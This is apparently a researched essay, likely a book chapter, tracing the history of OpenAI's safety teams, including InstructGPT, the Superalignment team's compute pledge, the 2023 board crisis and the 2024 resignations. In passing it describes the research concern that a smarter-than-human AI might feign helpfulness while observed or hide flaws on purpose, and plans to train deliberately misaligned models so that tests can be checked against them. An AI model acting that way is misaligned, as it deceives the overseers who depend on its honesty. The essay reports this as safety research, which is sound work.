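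In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers, the first time it had used its alignment research in a product. OpenAI acknowledged that the models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe", and that a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful instructions better.

Christiano and Askell had left OpenAI, but both are co-authors on the paper for work they did there. An early version of the system was already running in January 2021, when Leike had only just arrived. The new team finished and extended work that the old team had started.

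OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and called it a "sibling model to InstructGPT" (OpenAI, 2022). It had trained the model by the same methods, with slightly different data. The many people OpenAI credited included Leike and several others from the InstructGPT paper. So a technique that alignment researchers had developed to make models safer helped produce the most successful product in the company's history.

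Whether this was a victory for safety is debatable. The technique probably made ChatGPT more truthful and less offensive. It also made ChatGPT far easier to sell. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said that the method makes models much more commercially valuable, which gives AI companies a reason to pay for such research. This incentive helps research that improves products but not research that would delay them, and the extra revenue makes delay more expensive.

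In 2022 the alignment team had two halves. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's most capable current models, including GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that would arise only with future systems. After ChatGPT took off, the practical work became a project of more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, spread across other teams, while Leike's researchers kept the long-term work. Leike told AXRP that turning a model into a polished product had never been the alignment team's role.

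### Did the first exit empty the safety effort?

Safety work at OpenAI did not shrink between the two exits, at least by headcount. The best figures come from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) by Jacob Hilton, who was then a researcher at the company. At the end of 2020, the main alignment group, apart from interpretability, was Christiano's seven-person Reflection team. By August 2022, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 people working on alignment, 15 on policy research and 100 on capabilities (making models more powerful).

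Hilton was defending his employer, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of his post. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of his claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The post's head counts are easier to trust than its opinions, because several of the colleagues who gave him feedback would have noticed a wrong count.

But the count of seven leaves out interpretability research, most of which stopped at OpenAI when Olah left, even though several of his old team stayed. It also leaves out policy staff such as Clark and model builders such as Brown who cared about safety but worked on other things. Hilton later added that the figure did not give a complete picture of the split. By 2023 OpenAI was doing interpretability research again, this time with AI models doing much of the analysis.

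Safety staff were slower to regain authority. Dario Amodei had helped set the direction of all research, while Leike ran one team. According to Hilton, researchers largely chose their own topics, but leadership controlled staffing and resources. Hilton thought OpenAI should put more into alignment than it did.

More promisingly, Sutskever was spending half his time on safety by August 2022. That month, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out the alignment team's plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. The Superalignment team took over this plan a year later.

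### Karnofsky's board seat

Safety staff also lost a sympathetic director as a result of the first exit. Holden Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start a competitor. The exact date is unknown, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

Holden Karnofsky could hardly have stayed on OpenAI's board, because directors see confidential plans and his wife and brother-in-law, Daniela and Dario Amodei, were now running a rival. If anything, it is surprising that he stayed for most of a year after they left. His family tie to the Amodeis had helped them while they worked at OpenAI, but it didn't help the colleagues they left behind.

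Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021, which made the loss smaller than it might have been. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, so she knew the arguments about AI risk well. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but unlike him, she did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board.

### The Superalignment team and the pledge of compute

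On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Sutskever and Leike would lead it together, and Sutskever made it his main research focus. Their goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years".

OpenAI started a new effort because the method behind InstructGPT relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. People can judge a short explanation of the Moon landing, but they could not reliably check a huge program written by a system cleverer than they are. Such a system might hide a flaw on purpose. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the task was to distinguish an AI that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking.

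The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human researcher and run many copies of it. It would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see if its tests detected them. Leike admitted to AXRP that using AI to solve a problem created by AI was "somewhat crazy", but thought it was the best plan available. The team had about 20 people, and he expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

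Running many copies of an AI researcher takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI pledged a share of its compute to the work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different terms. Near the top, the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it commits "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence.

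The wording matters because the pledge later became a grievance. There are at least three uncertainties in it:

- **The total.** Leike explained that "secured to date" covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. Compute it bought later did not count. If its total doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four.
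- **The schedule.** "Over the next four years" most naturally means that OpenAI would spread the compute over that time, but it did not promise any particular amount in any particular year.
- **The recipient.** OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike told 80,000 Hours that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

Most people heard a simpler version. A South China Morning Post headline described the effort as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview introduced it in much the same way, although Leike then corrected the description.

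Even on the narrow reading, the promise was large. Leike thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined, and he took it as proof that OpenAI was serious, since nobody had forced the company to make it. But nobody outside the company could force it to keep the promise either, and a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the compute.

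Leike also described to AXRP the situation he most wanted to avoid. A company has a system that could earn a billion dollars a week and is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. The company delays the release by a week, then another. The experts' tests are inconclusive, they ask for more time, and commercial pressure grows. Leike wanted to get very good at measuring alignment so that there would be less to argue about. He also wanted independent auditors, because his own team was part of OpenAI.

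This was a research answer to a problem that is partly about authority. Better measurements help if the people in charge want to know the answer. OpenAI had given the team a research goal and a promise of compute, but no power to hold back a release. The team did have a vote on the board through Sutskever, the only person working mainly on safety who had one.

### The crisis of November 2023

By autumn 2023, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board and had not been replaced. Six directors remained: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. A majority could remove any director without warning, so the outsiders needed one more vote to remove Altman, and realistically only Sutskever would give it to them.

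Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Vacancies that nobody had planned for this purpose gave him the chance. According to *New York Times* reporting discussed at the time by the programmer Simon Willison, the remaining directors had been quarrelling for over a year, partly over how to fill those seats.

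In the same reporting, three people familiar with the matter said that before the first exit, Amodei and other researchers had gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and that they left after they failed. If so, Altman's suspicion that people were complaining about him to the directors eventually proved right, whether or not the particular accusation he made in the conference room was true.

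Sutskever contributed a 52-page memo to the second attempt. The outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

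Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that it had not occurred to him to check her stories with anyone else. In one item, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

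This means the directors were relying heavily on one executive, Murati, whose stories reached them through another, Sutskever, who had his own quarrel with Altman. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October, and Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. None of this shows that Murati's stories were false.

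On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board, and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", without giving examples. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive two days later, denied that the board had removed Altman over a particular disagreement about safety. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the directors' case, but mainly because they felt they could not oversee it if they could not believe what Altman told them.

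That weekend the board discussed merging with Anthropic. When the testimony became public, The Information noted that such a deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly.

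This account relies on the memory of one man, who disliked the proposal. In 2019, Amodei had fought to ensure that Microsoft could not stop a safer project from acquiring OpenAI. Four years later, the directors were considering such a deal with his own company, and by then OpenAI's staff were a bigger obstacle to it than any contract.

On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research team. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's removal. He had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, as remembered by Sutskever, who disagreed.

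The 97% support for the letter is poor evidence that employees opposed caution. They had heard almost nothing about the board's reasons. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. Toner later said that many also feared retaliation if they failed to support Altman. People who worked on safety presumably shared all these motives and also worried that if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit's board would no longer control the technology at all.

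In Hirschman's terms, the staff used the threat of exit to overrule the board. Amodei's group had been too small to do that in 2020. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its employees, whom Microsoft was ready to hire.

### The board as a route for safety concerns

Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

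The immediate loss for safety staff was Sutskever's vote on the board. He jointly led the Superalignment team and had been one of six directors in July, but by December the team had no one on the board. Toner and McCauley, the directors most likely to listen to a researcher who thought the company was being careless, had also left. The board still had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but everyone had seen its attempt fail. Complaints to the directors therefore had much less force, because the threat of dismissal was hard to believe.

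On a more hopeful view, the attempt discredited the people who made it more than it discredited the board's power. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. Directors who had checked the evidence themselves and explained it to the staff might have kept more employees on their side. The new directors had run large organisations.

I doubt this was much comfort to a worried employee in early 2024. In March the law firm WilmerHale finished its investigation and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, who had led or advised the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart. Anyone on the Superalignment team who wanted to complain about him to the directors would now face a board that included him but not Sutskever.

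## Who left in 2024, and why?

William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024, less than three months after Altman's return. He announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, and described some of his work. When somebody asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". About twenty people who worked on safety or policy left the company that year.

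The people who left in 2024 mostly went one at a time, whereas Amodei's colleagues had planned their exit together in 2020. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Goldman (2024) for the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI*. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up".

### The leavers

| Person | Post or main work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | How, and where to |
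|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Researcher on the Superalignment team | February | Resigned |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher on the Superalignment team | April | Dismissed; later founded a hedge fund |
| Pavel Izmailov | Researcher, previously on the Superalignment team | April | Dismissed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Resigned |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Governance and legal researcher | April | Resigned; Institute for Law & AI |
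| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and joint head of the Superalignment team | May | Resigned; founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment and joint head of the Superalignment team | May | Resigned; Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, head of alignment science | August | Resigned; Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Resigned; independent policy research |
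| Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | November | Resigned; co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November | Resigned |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, former head of the Policy Frontiers team | Late in the year | Resigned |

Several of the spring dates come from a list that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compiled that May in *OpenAI*. He also counted Ryan Lowe, who had worked closely with Leike and said only that he had "a few projects in the oven". Mowshowitz left out O'Keefe because O'Keefe worked on policy and law. But according to Gizmodo, O'Keefe was on the governance team for over four years, so he counts as safety staff in the wider sense.

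Goldman names seven more researchers who had left by late August: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. The vice president of people and the heads of social impact and of nonprofit initiatives also left that spring, but reducing harm from AI systems was not their job.

Press reports differ on when Leike resigned. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) dates the resignation to Tuesday 14 May, within hours of Sutskever's announcement, when Leike posted only "I resigned". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) dates it to Friday 17 May, when Leike published his reasons. Leike said his last day was Thursday 16 May.

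Two people in the table also built models. Sutskever had led model research since the company began. Schulman had helped lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into something like ChatGPT, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'*.

### How many had gone by August 2024

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI, and that only about 16 were left. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and made this estimate four months after leaving, though he still had friends working on safety there.

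The published names support him. Goldman's seven, Schulman, Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself make 14, exactly the difference between 30 and 16. (Lowe would make it 15, and Kokotajlo may have drawn his boundary differently.)

In December 2023 the Superalignment team published a paper on "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who will one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. Seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024.

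Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. Many others worked on the safety of current products, and he acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, so his figures don't show that OpenAI had halved its safety work as a whole. But the group he counted was shrinking while the company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by the following autumn.

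OpenAI did not answer Goldman's request for comment before she published. A day later, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the statements Goldman quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others.

### Leike on priorities

Leike explained why he left in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.

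He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), alignment and the effects of AI on society. He did not think the company was on course to get these right. He wrote that in recent years OpenAI's safety culture and procedures had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

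His complaint about resources was milder than many later retellings. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had "sometimes" struggled for compute, so its research had become harder. He did not mention the 20% pledge or blame Altman or anyone else by name, and he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could change the company's culture.

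The timing suggests that recent events, as well as a long disagreement, led to the departures. *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike, according to a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, the day before the two announced they were leaving. It was probably one of the products Leike had in mind.

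Leike soon went to lead alignment work at Anthropic, as Wccftech reported, so he stood to gain somewhat if people thought badly of OpenAI. But he had defended the company warmly less than a year earlier, and he gave up leading a team he said he loved. His colleagues took him seriously. Carroll Wainwright, another OpenAI researcher, wrote when Leike resigned that nobody had pushed harder to make AGI safe and beneficial.

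### Did OpenAI break the 20% pledge?

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported in Fortune on what happened to the compute that OpenAI had pledged in July 2023. He relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their stakes in the company or both.

OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, or extra time on graphics processors. Kahn's sources said that leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's total budget never came close to the promised 20%. Someone from the team told TechCrunch, as quoted by thezvi, that the company often denied requests for a fraction of that amount.

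Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. Murati's new role in 2020 was supposed to combine safety with products and partnerships. If Kahn's sources are right, she had to ration processors among these areas, and alignment research often lost out. Neither she nor McGrew responded to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. Some reports said he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after the crisis he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. The refusals could have been punishment for his vote against Altman. Another source disputed that account, saying the team had been short of compute from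 the start. If so, a general preference for other work explains more of the shortage than the crisis does.

Whether any of this broke the promise depends on what OpenAI had promised. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever given the team a clear way of calculating the 20%, and listed three possible readings. They come out very differently. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that its fleet later grew to 300:

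| Possible meaning | Units for alignment | Share of the July 2023 fleet | Share of a fleet three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1 or 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2, then 14 to 17 | 1 or 2%, then 14 to 17% | 0.3 to 0.7%, then 4.7 to 5.7% |

Even on the most generous reading of the promise, alignment would get only about a fifteenth of the larger fleet. Some outsiders had noticed this, including Zack Stein-Perlman, whom thezvi quotes. He wrote that the promised amount might be "quite little in 2027" and was confused that people thought it a big commitment.

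On the least generous reading of its promise, OpenAI could have given the team 1% for all ten months of its existence and still been on schedule. OpenAI also had not reserved all of the promised compute for this team. So the finding that the team never got near 20% does not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, when more than three years remained.

Even if OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the researchers so that they could plan for it. Instead, it refused their requests for processors. Other teams presumably wanted more processors too, but OpenAI had publicly promised this team a fifth of its compute. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had ruled out the team's more ambitious ideas.

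### How OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team

On 17 May, the day Leike published his reasons for leaving, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts to help the company meet its safety goals. According to Kahn, the company told the about 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

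Schulman became the scientific lead for alignment, and Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. OpenAI kept its other safety teams, including the Preparedness team, which it had set up in October 2023 to study catastrophic risks from its models.

It is unclear whether OpenAI began dissolving the team before or after Leike resigned. Kahn reports that the company disbanded it after he resigned, but OpenAI told Axios for *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that the integration had begun "weeks ago". If it had, the resignations did not cause the dissolution, and Leike may have resigned partly because he was already losing his team. He didn't mention this in his posts, so perhaps the earlier changes were small.

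Companies can have ordinary management reasons for spreading safety researchers across teams. Axios noted that Google and Meta had reorganised their responsibility and safety teams in similar ways, arguing that the work should take place throughout the company. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it early, and InstructGPT had shown that alignment research could reach customers quickly. Critics replied that a separate team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

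The case for integration is weaker for the Superalignment team's research, which dealt with systems that did not exist yet. InstructGPT improved the product, so other teams had reason to want it, but a product team with a deadline has little reason to give processors to research on future systems. If the Superalignment team's members were spread across the company, their work would depend on someone being willing to protect it.

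A different explanation is that OpenAI's leaders had become less worried about AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* asked whether the company had overestimated the risk. The commentator Colin Fraser, also quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thought OpenAI could not afford basic research into what he called science fiction scenarios, but could not drop them because they were central to its public message. Mowshowitz doubted that money was the problem, given how easily OpenAI could raise it, and thought a clash of cultures fitted the facts better.

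### Altman's and Brockman's reply

Altman replied to Leike's posts the same day, writing that he was sad to see Leike go and that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". A longer statement followed on Saturday, written by Brockman and signed by him and Altman.

Much of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's reply to Jan Leike's resignation defended OpenAI's record. They wrote that the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before the idea was popular, and done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely. They also cited its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for assessing dangerous abilities in new models. They expected future systems to act on people's behalf, and wrote that making these safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work". They did not yet know when such systems would meet OpenAI's safety standard for release, but said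 "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

They also said that nobody had a proven playbook for AGI, so OpenAI would rely on rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and what it learned from experience. Kahn took this to mean that the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theorizing about how to make later ones safe. But they also promised to continue research "targeting different timescales" and mentioned scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's main subjects.

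Part of the disagreement was therefore about research strategy, and reasonable people can hold Altman's and Brockman's view, since one learns a lot about a system by using it. But this did not address Leike's complaint, which was about how much effort went into the problems he listed. Those problems largely concerned the next generations of models and included practical matters such as security and monitoring. Altman and Brockman also did not discuss in their statement the compute pledge, the refused requests or the dissolution of the team.

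The journalist Timothy Lee, who was not worried about AI causing human extinction, asked questions that the statement did not answer. He asked whether Altman had stopped thinking AI was dangerous, or still thought so but considered the team badly managed or its approach mistaken. He also asked whether the team's resources would go to a new effort.

### Kokotajlo's loss of confidence

Leike objected mostly to OpenAI's priorities, while Kokotajlo quit because he had gradually lost trust in its leaders and their ability to handle AGI. He told Vox, as quoted by The Decoder, that he had joined hoping OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI. "It slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen," he said. He also gave up a stake worth at least 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement.

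In August he told Goldman he believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to developing AGI and not ready for what would follow. His worries about the culture had begun before the board crisis, but the crisis "sealed the deal" because it removed the directors most concerned with AGI safety. Afterwards it seemed to him that Altman and Brockman were consolidating power, though he conceded that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes, and he wished he had left sooner.

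He complained of a chilling effect on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. He also thought the company had betrayed a plan "that we had as of 2022" to test AI systems for long-term dangers, get companies to commit voluntarily to how they would respond, and use the results as a model for laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed such a law, SB 1047, which California's legislature was considering.

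The disagreement was about policy as much as about anyone's honesty. Goldman reported that the leading AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought people like Kokotajlo exaggerated the danger and would end up stifling useful technology. Someone who agreed with them could see OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as sensible. But OpenAI had told its recruits that AGI might be very dangerous, and Kokotajlo was judging the company by that standard.

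He told Goldman that he had learned useful things in his two years at OpenAI and had "probably made a positive difference". He thought that the incentives of those who stayed, together with what most of their colleagues believed, made it easy for them to conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race.

Speaking to Vox in May, an unnamed insider had described the same loss of trust in Altman as "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Like Amodei's friends in 2020, the people who left in 2024 said little in public about any particular model being too dangerous to release.

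### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner instead worried that somebody would steal OpenAI's technology. In 2023 a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI kept the incident private. Aschenbrenner then wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company's security was not good enough to stop spies from China and elsewhere. He says that the memo caused tension between the board and the leadership, and that human resources gave him a warning.

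OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also says the company told him explicitly that his memo about the company's security was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI says the memo had nothing to do with it.

This can't be settled without the document or an account from someone who was in the room. Companies sometimes dismiss employees for sharing internal papers, and OpenAI cannot easily defend itself publicly without revealing what it wanted to keep secret. Mowshowitz allowed for that possibility, although the breach sounded technical and harmless to him from what he had read. If Aschenbrenner's version is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a safety concern to the directors. Aschenbrenner was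 also reputedly an ally of Sutskever, which suspicious readers may see as another possible motive.

OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time, also over an alleged leak. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he had already moved off the Superalignment team. Izmailov did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and much less is known about his case than about Aschenbrenner's. Neither man chose to leave, so they should not be counted among the researchers who "gave up". That June, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that AI systems might be doing AI research by 2027 and warned again about theft by foreign governments.

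### Brundage on independence and readiness

Miles Brundage had spent over six years at OpenAI and had led its policy research. By 2024 he was advising the executives and the board on readiness for AGI, which he called essentially his dream job. In October he announced that he was leaving, and he gave three reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*.

The limits on publishing had become too much for Brundage. So many people scrutinised OpenAI's output that he could not write about all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint, but Brundage was far friendlier about it, which makes it more likely that the constraints were real.

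He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial but found it difficult while working with the same people every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He believed the debate needed more independent voices.

Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations, and thought he could do more about the world's preparations from outside. He was pleased with the recent additions to the board and with OpenAI's growing investment in safety, so his post doesn't strongly support reading his explanation as a polite way of saying that the executives and board had stopped listening.

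In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world isn't either. By "ready" he meant able to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for everyone's benefit. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. He said the outcome would depend on regulation, company culture and how difficult safety proved to be.

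Unlike Kokotajlo, Brundage still recommended working at OpenAI. He thought it was one of the most useful things most people could hope to do, especially in safety and security, but that policy research was the work that most often benefited from being done outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported his decision to leave. OpenAI offered his next project funding and early access to models, and would have no right to review what he published, but he had not yet decided whether to accept.

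Brundage thanked Altman, among others, for comments on earlier drafts. Someone who shows a farewell post to his chief executive, and may later accept the company's money, has reasons to soften his criticism, though that does not make the post insincere.

His departure and the accompanying end of the AGI Readiness team made other people reconsider. Richard Ngo, who had been at OpenAI since 2021, left three weeks later. In his message to colleagues, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to believe that his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term". He thought OpenAI was well on track to make AGI, but had come to see how much harder it was to help it go well. He also said that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, according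 to DatacenterDynamics.

Rosie Campbell left after Brundage. She had led the Policy Frontiers team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, and had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on how to govern AI agents. She was glad OpenAI had supported such unusual policy research, but with Brundage and the team gone, she no longer saw a place for herself to do it. Christiano had given a similar reason in 2021.

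### Farewells without a safety complaint

Sutskever left for a project that was personally meaningful to him and gave no safety reason. In his farewell he called OpenAI's progress miraculous and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki. Hetzner reasonably took this to suggest that safety concerns were not why he left.

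This was probably not all he thought. Six months earlier he had voted to remove Altman, after telling the directors that Altman habitually lied. Bloomberg reported that the two had clashed over how fast to develop AI, and his next project was a company called Safe Superintelligence. His public apology in November 2023 suggests he may have changed his mind. He may also have wanted to part on good terms, or had contractual reasons to be polite. He had effectively stopped working at OpenAI after the crisis, months before he formally resigned in May.

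Schulman's farewell note is harder to reconcile with Leike's account, because Schulman directly denied Leike's complaint. He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in that research. He said he was moving to Anthropic because he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, among people "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reproduces the note.

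Schulman had been the scientific lead for alignment since May, so he knew how much support the work was getting. Leike had described the months before that, when his team was politically weak. OpenAI may well have given alignment more support after Leike's posts and Kahn's article embarrassed the company. Or Schulman, a co-founder whose work had helped make ChatGPT, may have found it easier to get what he asked for. His move to Anthropic is still significant, since he thought he would find the colleagues he wanted at a rival. But a single move is limited evidence, and he left Anthropic too after about six months, when Fortune (2025) reported that he was joining Murati's new company.

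Lilian Weng, who had led the team responsible for the safety of OpenAI's products, also left without complaint. She felt "ready to reset and explore something new" and had extremely high confidence in the team she was leaving, according to AINews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati.

Weng's later career suggests that she meant it. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that she stepped down from Thinking Machines in July 2026 because the work was damaging her health, and that OpenAI rehired her within days. She returned to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous thing an AI company can do. If Weng had left OpenAI because she thought it reckless, she probably would not have come back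 to help with it.

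## Why did the first group leave quietly and the second speak out?

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in the last week of December 2020, in a post called "Organizational update from OpenAI". The post began with the year's successes, mentioned his departure in the second paragraph and ended by wishing everyone a happy new year. Less than four years later, a former OpenAI researcher told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he could have stolen the company's most advanced models.

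### The announcement of December 2020

According to OpenAI, Amodei and his colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI said it supported the move, and Altman wished Amodei "and his co-founders" all the best and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI also quoted Amodei from a staff meeting earlier that month, where he had thanked Altman, praised the work they had done together and told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

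This meeting ended with OpenAI locking the leavers' laptops. People often say gracious things when they resign, so the quotation is probably accurate. The post misled readers mainly by omission. OpenAI gave no reason for the departure beyond the focus on research and named only Amodei among those leaving, so readers did not learn that the vice president of safety and policy and the head of policy were going with him. In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger.

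OpenAI also didn't mention that Amodei had asked to report directly to the board. The word "co-founders" shows that Altman expected a new organisation, but few readers would have guessed from "a new project" that it would be a competitor. The departing staff were partly responsible for that description, since OpenAI attributed it to them ("they tell us").

Anthropic's founders stayed polite for years. But To Vima reported that Amodei wrote to his staff in early 2026 about "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

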